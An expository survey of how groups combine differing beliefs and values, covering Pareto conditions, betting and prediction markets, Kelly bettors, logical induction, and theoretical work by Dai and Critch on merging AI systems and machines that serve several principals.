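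Dynamic rationality also assumes that a group's preferences depend only on its members' current preferences. That excludes a linear pool with Raiffa's changing weights, which updates by Bayes' rule too but depends on members' past beliefs.

### Fixing the utilities and leaving the beliefs open

Ann and Bob are guessing a number from 1 to 7, each equally likely. Ann privately learns that it is 1, 2, 3 or 7, and Bob that it is 4, 5, 6 or 7. Each now gives 7 a probability of 1/4, so both prefer a ticket that pays if the number is not 7 to one that pays if it is. Because they agree about every relevant probability, the strict-preference version of the restricted condition requires the group to choose the first ticket, even though their combined information shows that the number is 7.

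This example simplifies a case in Pivato and Tchouante. Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato named the problem complementary ignorance. The linear pool of Ann's and Bob's beliefs gives 7 a probability of 1/4, while the geometric pool gives it 1, because every other number has zero probability for either Ann or Bob. The geometric pool does not always recover private evidence this well, as the example of the two climate experts showed.

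Pivato and Tchouante conclude that settling both beliefs and utilities with one theorem is a mistake. How to weigh people's interests is an ethical question, what the group should believe is a question about evidence, and the best way to combine beliefs varies from case to case. In 2020, Mongin and Pivato had separated the two problems by distinguishing an objective source of uncertainty, such as dice, from a subjective one. A Pareto condition limited to the objective source yields Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. It also makes everyone's probabilities for the dice the same, but it doesn't connect the group's beliefs about the subjective source to the members' beliefs.

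In work published in 2024, Pivato and Tchouante dropped the assumption that the group has a randomizing device, such as dice, whose probabilities everyone accepts. They used an idea that Henri Poincaré had applied to roulette wheels. Ann and Bob may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but if their distributions are smooth, both give each possible value of a distant decimal digit a probability close to 1/10, and they come closer to agreeing the more distant the digit is. Prizes that depend on distant digits therefore work almost like Harsanyi's lotteries. Pivato and Tchouante require only that if all the members clearly prefer one such prize scheme to another as the digits get more distant, the group does not have the opposite preference. They proved that, provided the members agree on the ranking of at least one pair of lotteries, this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is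 a weighted sum of the members' utilities with no negative weights.

The condition doesn't constrain what the group believes about the temperature. The theorem also covers many kinds of group that have a set of distributions instead of one. Private evidence can't produce misleading agreement here, since a weather forecast leaves the probabilities of distant digits almost unchanged.

A group that wants its beliefs tied to its members' can add a separate condition for acts that share the same two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks the same way. For Bayesians, this condition again implies a linear pool, and for groups with Bewley preferences it implies a credal set inside the members' convex hull. The condition does apply to Ann and Bob's tickets, so complementary ignorance returns.

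None of this restores the full Pareto condition for groups with imprecise beliefs. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves another impossibility theorem for a broader class of group preferences that can reflect members' beliefs more flexibly.

### Is it paternalistic?

These weaker conditions all let a group reject what every member wants, which can look paternalistic. If two competent adults understand a bet and both want it, it isn't obvious why anyone else's view of their probabilities should matter.

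Part of the reply is that refusing to endorse a choice is different from forbidding it. Gilboa and colleagues wrote in 2004 that they objected only to using the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not to the duel itself. Their later paper on betting adds that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. An observer can know that the duellists' beliefs are incompatible without knowing which of them is the better shot. Gilboa and colleagues find regulation most attractive for institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds, where people could lose their savings on a bet they did not choose.

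This reply assumes that people can be wrong about probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues regard probabilities as neither purely objective nor purely subjective, since people argue about them and try to persuade each other. Someone who considers them purely subjective has no reason to think that either party to a bet is mistaken.

An observer also can't easily prove from people's choices that their agreement is spurious. The first duellist's decision to fight fits a 0.85 probability of winning, with utilities of 1 for winning and −5 for losing. It fits equally well with a probability of 0.5 and utilities of 1.7 and −1.5. If the second description fits both men, they have the same beliefs and simply enjoy duelling. Seeing more choices would help the observer tell the two descriptions apart, but only if utilities are assumed not to depend on the state. Dietrich describes a position that Yves Sprumont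 defended in 2018, which rejects all talk of hidden beliefs and keeps the full Pareto condition.

The distinction between endorsing and forbidding is also of little help to a group that has to act as one agent. An outsider can decline to endorse the duel without forbidding it. But if Dick and Jane's committee must choose between *f* and *g*, declining to follow their agreement on *f* means choosing *g*. The committee can still tell them that at least one of them must be wrong about *E*, but Dick can accept that and still think that Jane is the one who is wrong.

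## Betting among holders of different priors, 1956 to 2016

People with different priors can bet against each other, as Ann and Bob could with a ticket on rain. Economists and computer scientists have studied whether repeated bets would give a group a single probability, even if its members never persuade each other.

### How an outsider can exploit a divided group

Suppose Ann and Bob manage a joint fund, and each may make small trades for it without asking the other. Ann gives rain a probability of 0.3, so at any price above 0.3 she will sell a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Bob gives rain a probability of 0.9, so he will buy the same ticket at any price below 0.9. An outsider can buy a ticket from Ann for just over 0.3 and sell it to Bob for just under 0.9. The outsider gains almost 0.6, and the fund loses the same amount whether or not it rains. The outsider can repeat this arbitrage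 until the fund runs out of money.

The trick fails if Ann and Bob must both approve every trade. Bob won't approve selling a ticket for 0.3 when he thinks it is worth 0.9, and Ann won't approve buying one for 0.9. More generally, every trade Ann approves has a positive expected value by her probabilities, so the sum of those trades does too, and it can't be a loss in every state.

To outsiders, the pair looks like a dealer who buys below 0.3, sells above 0.9 and does nothing in between. This is safe, but it can mean missing a certain profit. Suppose an outsider offers to buy a ticket from the fund for 0.7 and, separately, to sell it one for 0.5. Accepting both offers would earn the fund a certain 0.2, but Bob vetoes the sale and Ann vetoes the purchase. They would collect the profit only if they considered the offers together.

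Ann and Bob could also trade with each other first. The more Ann has bet on dry weather, the less willing she is to sell another ticket, and Bob likewise becomes less willing to buy as his own bet grows. Eventually both would buy or sell at the same price, which leaves the outsider nothing to exploit. Finding that price requires knowing how much each of them bets.

### Kelly's rule

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while bookmakers are still offering even money. The wire is noisy, so the news is right only, say, 60 percent of the time. The gambler would maximise expected capital by betting everything on every game, but would almost certainly go broke eventually.

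If the gambler instead bets a fraction *x* of their capital each time, a win multiplies the capital by 1 + *x* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *x*. The long-run growth rate per bet is 0.6 log(1 + *x*) + 0.4 log(1 − *x*). This is highest at *x* = 0.2, where the capital grows by about 2 percent per bet.

A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Kelly's reason was that logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He insisted that the reason had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. The argument holds only if the gambler reinvests. A gambler who is allowed one dollar a week and cannot reinvest the winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

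If there are tickets on every outcome and nobody takes a commission, the rule simplifies to having the bettor divide all their wealth among the outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities, regardless of the odds on offer.

### A market of Kelly bettors

Give Ann and Bob half of the total wealth each, and let both follow Kelly's rule:

| | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on rain tickets | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
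| Spent on dry tickets | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Wealth if it rains | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Wealth if it stays dry | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1 |

The holders of winning tickets receive the whole pot of 1, and each winning ticket pays 1, so the bettors share exactly one rain ticket, which costs 0.60. With any number of bettors, the price is the linear pool *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where *w*ᵢ is bettor *i*'s share of the wealth and *p*ᵢ is their probability of rain.

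If it rains, a bettor's new share of the wealth is *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ divided by the price. The shares therefore change by Bayes' rule, as the weights do in Raiffa's method, but through winnings, without anyone calculating them. After rain, Bob has 0.75 of the wealth, so if both bettors keep the same beliefs about the next day, the new price is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. After a dry day, it would be 0.375.

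Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved these results and measured the quality of the prices by logarithmic loss, which adds up −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome in each round. The market's total loss *L* can exceed any one bettor's total loss *L*ᵢ by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that bettor's starting share of the wealth. This is because the bettor's share after any number of rounds is *w* · e^(*L* − *L*ᵢ), which cannot exceed 1. For Ann and Bob the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69 in total, regardless of the weather or how many days they bet.

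In one simulation, 100 Kelly bettors started with equal wealth and random fixed beliefs, then bet for 150 rounds on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price followed the observed frequency very closely. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened 10 times, the richest bettors were those with beliefs near 2/3, and the distribution of wealth matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started with no idea of the frequency.

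Many real gamblers bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that betting a fraction λ of it is the same as betting the full amount after moving one's probability *p* towards the market price, to λ*p* + (1 − λ) × price. Some deference to the price seems sensible, since a simple average of everyone's predictions beat 99.7 percent of participants in an online sports forecasting contest. But when all 100 simulated bettors used λ = 0.2, the price kept swinging after the observed frequency had settled, as though recent rounds counted for more than old ones.

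The analysis assumes that bettors don't try to influence the price. This is reasonable for 100 small bettors but much less so for a committee of two, where Bob could get a better price by pretending to be less sure of rain.

### When accurate traders take over

If the bets continue long enough, traders who hold one belief may end up with all the money. Economists call the idea that markets reward accurate traders the market selection hypothesis. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) showed that inaccurate traders lose their wealth if all traders choose how much to save and discount the future at the same rate. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended the result to any allocation that nobody could improve for one trader without hurting another. In such an allocation, survival depends only on beliefs and patience,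 not on attitudes to risk, so traders need not follow Kelly's rule to survive.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) explains why this happens. Traders with different fixed beliefs about the daily chance of rain expect different long-run frequencies, so each will trade consumption in futures they consider impossible for more consumption in futures they expect. Only a trader with correct beliefs has bought consumption in the kind of future that occurs.

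When nobody is exactly right, a survival index decides who wins. The version in Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, is

log β − Σ *r*(*s*) · log(*r*(*s*)/*p*(*s*)),

where *r* is the true distribution, *p* is the trader's and β is the trader's discount factor, the weight they put on the next period relative to the present one. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the trader's beliefs. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually has almost nothing.

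Suppose it really rains on half of all days. The divergence is about 0.09 for Ann and 0.51 for Bob, so if they are equally patient, Ann ends up with all the wealth and the price settles at 0.3, which is less accurate than the first day's price of 0.6. Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that selecting the most accurate trader destroys any accuracy that came from balancing opposite errors. Patience can also outweigh accuracy, so Bob would end up with all the wealth instead if his discount factor were more than about 1.5 times Ann's.

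If the true chance of rain is about 0.64, Ann and Bob are equally accurate, and if they are also equally patient, neither vanishes. Their relative wealth then never settles, and the price repeatedly comes close to both 0.3 and 0.9. With more than three possible states, even a trader who ties for the highest index can vanish if the survivors' beliefs lie on all sides of that trader's.

These results also require complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every state at every future date. When markets are incomplete, over-optimistic traders may bid up the price of an asset so far that accurate traders prefer to spend now and save little. The optimists then save more and take over. Kogan and Ross, with two co-authors, found that markets select for accurate traders if either the economy's total resources or the traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, but not much more generally.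 The economist Jaroslav Borovička found another exception, which QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains. If people's dislike of risk is separate from their willingness to shift consumption over time, traders with distorted beliefs can survive and even dominate.

So trade can reduce a group to one prior even if the losers never change their minds, but this requires repeated bets on questions that get settled. Trade may also give control to the most patient member or, if all the members are wrong, to the least wrong.

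### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a simulated market of this general kind to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Standard probability theory can't represent uncertainty about mathematics. If a distant digit of π is a 7, that follows logically from what a reasoner already knows, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, and someone who hasn't done the calculation needs another method.

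In this market, a share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and its price on a given day is the algorithm's current probability. A separate process proves theorems one after another. The traders are all the strategies computable in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

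Each day, the algorithm meets this requirement in three steps. First, it scales down each trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than its budget, no matter which undecided statements turn out to be true. It then adds up all the orders as though they came from one firm, giving smaller weights to traders further down the list. Finally, it searches for prices at which this firm has almost nothing to gain.

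Such prices exist because orders vary continuously with prices. Suppose a rule raises a price when the firm would buy and lowers it when the firm would sell, but keeps it between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm searches for a close approximation to these prices, which limits the firm's gains to 2^(−*n*) on day *n* and to less than 1 in total. No single trader can exploit the resulting prices, because if one could, the firm could too.

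An example with two traders shows how the prices combine different opinions. When the price is *x*, one orders 0.3 − *x* shares and the other orders 0.9 − *x*, where a negative order is a sale. With equal weights, the orders cancel at a price of 0.6.

The resulting probabilities have many attractive properties. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 percent. A statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 0.8 ends up with a price very close to 0.8. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* contrasts logical induction with an ordinary prediction market that pays out on proofs. Such a market would only estimate whether a statement is provable, whereas logical induction gives sensible prices even to statements that nobody can prove or refute.

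Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, its guarantees concern the long run, and it doesn't make decisions. Its traders are also strategies, with no tastes for a group to respect. A huge collection of conflicting strategies can produce sharp probabilities, but here they are sharp because the design requires one price for both buying and selling. A dealer who could quote two prices, as Ann and Bob's fund did, could leave an interval between them.

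### One price without agreement

Ann still gives rain a probability of 0.3 when the price is 0.6. After trading, she will have 0.25 if it rains and 0.875 if it doesn't. With logarithmic utility, the value of a little extra money is proportional to 1 divided by wealth. Weighted by her probabilities, extra money is worth 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 to her if it rains and 0.7/0.875 = 0.8 if it doesn't, so she would pay 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0.6 for another small ticket. For Bob the values are 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 and 0.1/0.125 = 0.8, so he would pay 0.6 too. The outsider can no longer profit from their disagreement, even though Ann's and Bob's probabilities are as far apart as before.

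The price also depends on how Ann and Bob feel about risk. As Beygelzimer and colleagues note, people with constant absolute risk aversion, whose appetite for a given gamble doesn't change with their wealth, produce a geometric pool instead of a linear one. Each buys tickets in proportion to the gap between their own log-odds and the market's, and these orders cancel when the market's log-odds are the weighted average. People who don't mind risk at all stake everything on the outcome they think is underpriced. With the same beliefs and equal wealth, Ann and Bob could therefore produce any of these prices:

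| Attitude to risk | Price of rain | Price after one rainy day |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly's rule | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, the same for both | about 0.66 | about 0.66 |
| Indifferent to risk | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In the last row, Ann loses all her money on the first rainy day, and the price then equals Bob's probability. In the middle row, winnings don't affect later bets, so the weather changes the price only if it changes someone's beliefs.

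A group that used the market price as its prior would therefore have beliefs that depended on its members' wealth and tolerance for risk. If markets are complete, trading leads to an allocation that maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own beliefs. Dick and Jane could rank acts by the same kind of weighted sum.

### When people with imprecise beliefs refuse to bet

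People bet much less than one would expect of Bayesians with different priors. In *Sharing Beliefs* (1999; published in *Econometrica* in 2000), Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues took this as evidence against the Bayesian model and asked when people with credal sets would bet.

They assumed that people judge each option by its lowest expected utility over their credal set, a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler had proposed in 1989. They also assumed that everyone is risk-averse and that the group's total wealth is the same in every state, so there is no shared loss to insure against. Under these assumptions, if the group starts without bets, no bet can benefit some members and harm none if and only if at least one distribution belongs to every member's credal set.

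For example, let Ann's probabilities for rain run from 0.2 to 0.5 and Bob's from 0.4 to 0.9. Ann will buy a ticket on rain only at a price below 0.2 and sell one only above 0.5. Bob will buy only below 0.4 and sell only above 0.9, so they won't trade at any price. If Ann's range were 0.2 to 0.4 and Bob's 0.6 to 0.9, she would sell him a small ticket for 0.5.

Three people may all accept a bet even when each pair shares a probability distribution. Suppose tomorrow will bring rain, snow or dry weather. Ann is sure that rain has a probability of 1/4, but she allows anything from 1/4 to 1/2 for snow and for dry weather. Bob is equally sure about snow and Carol about dry weather, and each allows the same range for the other two outcomes. Ann and Bob share the distribution that gives dry weather 1/2, so they won't bet with each other, and the same is true of the other pairs. But no distribution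 belongs to all three sets, because it would have to give each kind of weather 1/4, and those probabilities add up to only 3/4. So all three will accept a small bet in which Ann pays 2 if it rains, Bob pays 2 if it snows, Carol pays 2 if it is dry, and the other two receive 1 each. Each expects to gain 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4 under every distribution they allow.

Billot and colleagues say that people whose credal sets differ but overlap are in a "grey area" between agreeing and disagreeing. They add that a similar result holds under Bewley's rule.

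The overlap also protects a divided fund from the outsider. If Ann's range is 0.2 to 0.5 and Bob's is 0.4 to 0.9, the outsider would have to buy a ticket from Ann for more than 0.5 and sell it to Bob for less than 0.4, at a loss. Ann and Bob could then trade for the fund separately, without a veto or a single agreed price.

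## Merging AIs with different beliefs, 2008 to 2026

People who bet with each other remain separate agents, but AI systems might also be able to build one successor and hand over all their resources to it. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared this choice with that of two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but must keep making sure that managers act in the owners' interests. Two AIs would need to check only once, while building the successor, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI runs, and suggested that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. A later forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate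 at low cost*, also predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily than humans can, for example by combining their utility functions.

Dai's successor would maximise expected utility using one weighted average of the original AIs' priors and another of their utility functions. The averaged agent that overrules Dick and Jane works the same way. Dai soon noticed that AIs might refuse to merge into such an agent.

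### Two mergers that fail

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008) describes two AIs that find a safe with a combination lock. The next day they can try combinations for one dollar per try. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Their priors differ, and each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each tries its own combination, because the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A successor with the average of their priors would give each combination a probability of 0.45. It would value a try at only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so it wouldn't try either one. The AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

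The refusal depends on each AI valuing its own holdings. Each is happy to spend its own dollar on its own guess, and neither minds that the other is (as it sees things) wasting a dollar. Suppose instead that both have the same utility function, which counts the contents as 3 whoever opens the safe and adds 2 for each dollar that goes to another use. The plans are then worth:

| Plan | First AI | Second AI | Successor with averaged priors |
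|---|---|---|---|
| Try neither guess | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Try both guesses | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Try only the first AI's guess | 4.7 | 2 | 3.35 |
| Try only the second AI's guess | 2 | 4.7 | 3.35 |

The successor still tries neither guess, but it no longer overrules anything the two AIs agree on, because both of them also rank trying neither above trying both. When the AIs share a utility function, the successor's value for any plan is the average of their values, so averaging their priors can't go against a preference they share.

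When each AI cares about its own holdings, both prefer trying both guesses to trying neither, and the averaged successor ignores this shared preference. Their agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense, since a try is worth a dollar only if the guess has a probability above 2/3, and two different combinations can't both be that likely. An outsider might side with the successor for this reason, but a merger needs the AIs' consent, and they would be giving up a plan that each expects to be better.

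Dai's other example involves different tastes instead of different beliefs. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 if at least 60 percent becomes staples. Suppose a successor that adds the two utilities could succeed with paperclips 99 percent of the time and with staples 98 percent of the time. It would always make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Both AIs might accept a coin toss, which would give each nearly a 50 percent chance of success, but an expected-utility maximiser can at best be indifferent between a coin toss and the two goals it chooses between, and can never prefer the toss to both.

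The AIs can get around this problem by tossing a coin and then building a successor that pursues the winner's goal. A coin toss doesn't help with the safe. Dai concluded that standard decision theory was made for individuals, and that AIs representing groups may need a broader idea of rationality.

### Critch's theorem

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what kind of successor the AIs in the safe example would accept. Its theorem is about a machine that acts for two or more principals with different beliefs and utilities. The principals could be AIs, a couple with a household robot, or two countries that would otherwise race to build competing systems. They choose a policy, which is a complete plan for what the machine does after every possible sequence of observations and past actions. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one principal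 without being worse for another, judged by each principal's own beliefs and utilities.

To prove the theorem for two principals, plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are the two principals' expected utilities. The machine can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between any two policies, so every point on the line segment between them is also available. The points therefore fill a convex region. If a policy is Pareto optimal, its point lies on the outer edge of the region, and some straight line touches the region there without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, for which the policy maximises

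*w*₁ · E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ · E₂[*U*₂].

Here E₁ is the expectation under the first principal's beliefs, and E₂ is the expectation under the second's. Dick and Jane could rank acts by the same kind of sum. Critch's contribution was to show what such a sum implies for a machine that makes observations and acts on them.

Each principal's expected utility is a sum over the things the machine might observe. Each term is the probability of an observation *o* times the expected utility once the machine has observed it. The machine can plan its response to each observation separately, so after observing *o* it should choose the action that maximises

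*w*₁ · *P*₁(*o*) · E₁[*U*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂ · *P*₂(*o*) · E₂[*U*₂ | *o*].

The same reasoning applies to longer sequences of observations, where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities the principals gave to the whole sequence, given the machine's actions.

So the machine must evaluate each principal's utility using that principal's own beliefs, and multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the machine observed. The weights shift towards whoever predicted the observations better, just as wealth does in a market of Kelly bettors. If the principals have the same beliefs, *P*₁(*o*) and *P*₂(*o*) are equal and cancel out, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

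Two AIs with equal weights would accept a successor of this kind in the safe example. The successor values trying both guesses at 0.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 2.7 = 2.7 and trying neither at 2, so it tries both. If the first AI's guess opens the safe, and the second AI had given that guess no chance, the second AI's weight falls to zero and the successor serves only the first AI from then on.

### The cake

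*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the theorem with a robot that must divide a cake between two people, here called Ann and Bob. Each has a utility of 30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ann is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. The robot will see the cake before deciding how to divide it.

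Suppose the robot uses fixed weights, with *r* for Ann and 1 − *r* for Bob. Giving Ann the whole cake is worth 30*r*, giving it to Bob is worth 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it is worth 20. The colour makes no difference:

| Robot's rule | What it does | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's weight fixed below 1/3 | whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Ann's weight fixed between 1/3 and 2/3 | half each | 20 | 20 |
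| Ann's weight fixed above 2/3 | whole cake to Ann | 30 | 0 |
| Weights start equal and shift | to Ann if red, to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

In the last row, Ann and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to splitting the cake. At a fixed weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two actions and could choose between them based on the colour, but one person would still expect no more than 20.

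With shifting weights, the robot starts by giving each person a weight of 0.5. If the cake is red, Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Ann the cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob.

The weights can also shift without changing what the robot does. If Ann and Bob were each only 60 percent sure of the colour, a red cake would raise Ann's weight to 0.6. Giving her the whole cake would then be worth 18, less than splitting it, so the robot would still split it. The robot settles a bet only when Ann and Bob disagree enough that both want to bet.

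### An experiment on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple machine of this kind and tested it in a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment where the machine crosses a grid one square at a time towards a goal. One principal wanted it to reach the squares marked 1 and believed that every move would work as intended. The other wanted it to reach the squares marked 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20 percent chance of taking the machine to an unintended neighbouring square.

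Desai and colleagues calculated a policy that depended on the machine's position and the current weights, and ran it in both kinds of world. In the world without slipping, the machine first headed for goal 2 in the top right corner, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The principal who believed in slippery ice had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, while the principal who wanted goal 1 had been certain of them. The odds therefore moved by a factor of about 6 in favour of the second principal.

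In the slippery world, the machine slipped on its first move. The principal who had been certain it would not slip lost all their weight at once, and the machine went to goal 2. If that principal had allowed a 1 percent chance of slipping, the slip would have reduced their odds by a factor of 20, and they could have regained weight later.

Desai and colleagues also asked whether a losing principal might want to end the cooperation. At each step, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times in the world the losing principal believed in and recorded the average reward. In the world without slipping, the losing principal's expectations stayed high until the ninth frame, when the machine turned, and then they fell sharply. In the slippery world, the losing principal could see after one move that the machine would never reach their goal.

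The experiment used a small grid and simulated principals with fixed beliefs, so it mostly illustrates the theorem. But the falling expectations suggest that, in practice, a principal who agreed to the machine because it looked good at the start may soon have good reason to switch it off.

### A sharp successor without one prior

Critch's successor is sharp in one respect, because at any moment it has a single set of weights that gives every policy a number, so it can compare any two policies. It never has to fall back on a default, as Ann and Bob do when they share an umbrella and act only if they agree.

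But no single probability for red explains how the cake robot chooses. Suppose that before it sees the cake, the robot can promise Ann a small extra gift either if the cake is red or if it is green. By Ann's beliefs, the first promise is nine times as valuable, so the robot chooses it. If the gift is for Bob, the robot chooses the second promise. An observer would infer that the robot gives red a probability of 0.9 from its promises to Ann alone, and 0.1 from its promises to Bob alone.

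In the proof, Critch describes the machine as a Bayesian agent by adding an imaginary coin to the world. If the coin lands heads, events follow Ann's beliefs and her utility function is the right one to maximise. If it lands tails, events follow Bob's beliefs and his utility function is the right one. The machine never sees the coin, but its probability for heads starts at Ann's weight and changes by Bayes' rule exactly as her weight does. On this description, the machine has a sharp prior and gives red an overall probability of 0.5, the linear pool of Ann's and Bob's opinions. But its utilities depend on the coin, so this is another case of state-dependent utility.

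Critch calls the coin a fiction that links facts to what ought to be. Ann and Bob themselves may see no connection between the colour of a cake and who deserves it. Critch adds that a person who held several such outlooks at once might feel they were discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world, when they were only shifting weight from one outlook to another.

The successor keeps both priors, as a credal set would, but it can act even when they disagree. The weights set the rate at which it trades one principal's expected utility for the other's. It also never has a reason to abandon its original plan, because the weights shift as that plan requires at each step.

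### Bets that one side regrets

If the cake turns out green, Ann gets nothing. She agreed to the policy because she was confident about the colour, but she would then much rather have half the cake. In a machine that runs for years, each new observation can further reduce the influence of someone whose beliefs predict the world badly, even though the system was supposed to serve them too.

Critch does not recommend building machines this way, and told Daniel Filan in an interview about the theorem, "I don't think that's how you should do things." Critch studied Pareto optimal policies because they make cooperation more likely. Each party will walk away if the joint plan looks worse than what they could get alone, so a plan that wastes possible gains may fail needlessly. But Pareto optimal policies attract people by letting them bet on beliefs that may be false. Critch described this as a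 conflict between cooperation and fairness.

The interview itself served as an example. Suppose a guest agrees to use some recording software because most software companies are careful with data, while the host knows that this company isn't. Both expect to benefit, but the guest would have refused with the host's information. Critch's worst case for the theorem, which he thought unlikely, was that someone would simply run the formula. People would sign up because the machine looked good to each of them, and those with false beliefs would lose badly.

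Filan replied that people already live with institutions that reward knowledge, such as the stock market. Critch pointed to the Occupy Wall Street protests as evidence that many don't accept the results, and worried about a small minority using better predictions to gain control of most resources. Filan countered that people who know little about individual companies can still buy an index fund. This protects them from picking bad stocks, but Critch noted that it won't make them billionaires. The dispute matters more for a powerful AI than for a stock market, because a principal who has lost nearly all influence over the AI may be unable to regain it.

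Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) also discusses regret, in the context of agreements that people might make before advanced AI transforms the economy. Anyone who loses a fair bet or buys insurance they didn't need may regret the outcome, but it is more worrying if they later realise that they reasoned badly even given what they knew at the time. Forethought suggests letting an agreed AI model cancel deals that were badly conceived from the start, or limiting the share of future resources that anyone can stake, for instance to 10 percent.

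In Critch's setting, such limits reduce the gain each person expects from sharing a robot. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that neither person's weight may fall below 0.4. The robot then splits the cake whatever the colour, and each of them expects 20 instead of 27. The limit protects the loser by preventing the bet that made the joint robot attractive. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much better the robot is than their alternatives. If both would use a joint robot anyway, they may prefer the safer arrangement, but if they would share one only for the extra 7, the limit could send them back to competing.

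### What the principals still have to bargain over

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. Giving Ann all the weight is Pareto optimal, since any change that helps Bob would hurt her, but Bob has no reason to accept it. Equal weights don't guarantee fairness either, because their effect depends on the units of each person's utility, as in Harsanyi's theorem. In the cake example, any starting weight for Ann between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same policy, because the evidence from the colour is strong enough to outweigh the starting weight.

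The forum page *values handshakes* proposes that merging superintelligences could weight their values by their strength or their chance of winning a war. That works if they agree about those chances. If each side thinks it would probably win, their different beliefs also make them disagree about the weights.

A principal's fallback is what they expect to get if the talks fail. Each AI in the safe example has a fallback of 2.7, so it will reject any successor that offers less. Forethought's example of a deal between the United States and China shows how much fallbacks can depend on beliefs. Suppose one side will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units of resources, while the other gets 1. Both sides have logarithmic utility, which makes them very averse to risk. If each has a 50 percent chance of winning, each values the contest no more than a guaranteed 100 units, so both would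 eagerly accept 5,000.

Forethought assumes that the two sides agree about the odds, and says that none of the deals it discusses depends on their disagreeing. But if each side thinks it has a 95 percent chance of winning, the contest is as good for each as a guaranteed 10,000^0.95, or about 6,300 units. No fixed division of 10,000 units can give both sides that much.

Disagreement can block a deal with fixed shares, but a deal that settles a bet, with shares that depend on evidence, could still succeed. Suppose both sides accept a peaceful test of who would win the contest. With equal starting weights, Critch's rule gives 9,500 units to the predicted winner and 500 to the other side. Each side is 95 percent sure that it will be the predicted winner, so it values this deal as highly as a guaranteed 8,200 units. Both prefer the deal to the contest, and the loser gets 500 units instead of 1.

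Sometimes the weights don't determine a single policy. In the paperclip example, weights of 98 to 99 make the two goals equally valuable to the successor. It could then always make paperclips, always make staples, or toss a coin. All of these maximise the weighted sum, but only some leave both AIs better off than their fallbacks would. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that each set of weights determines one result.

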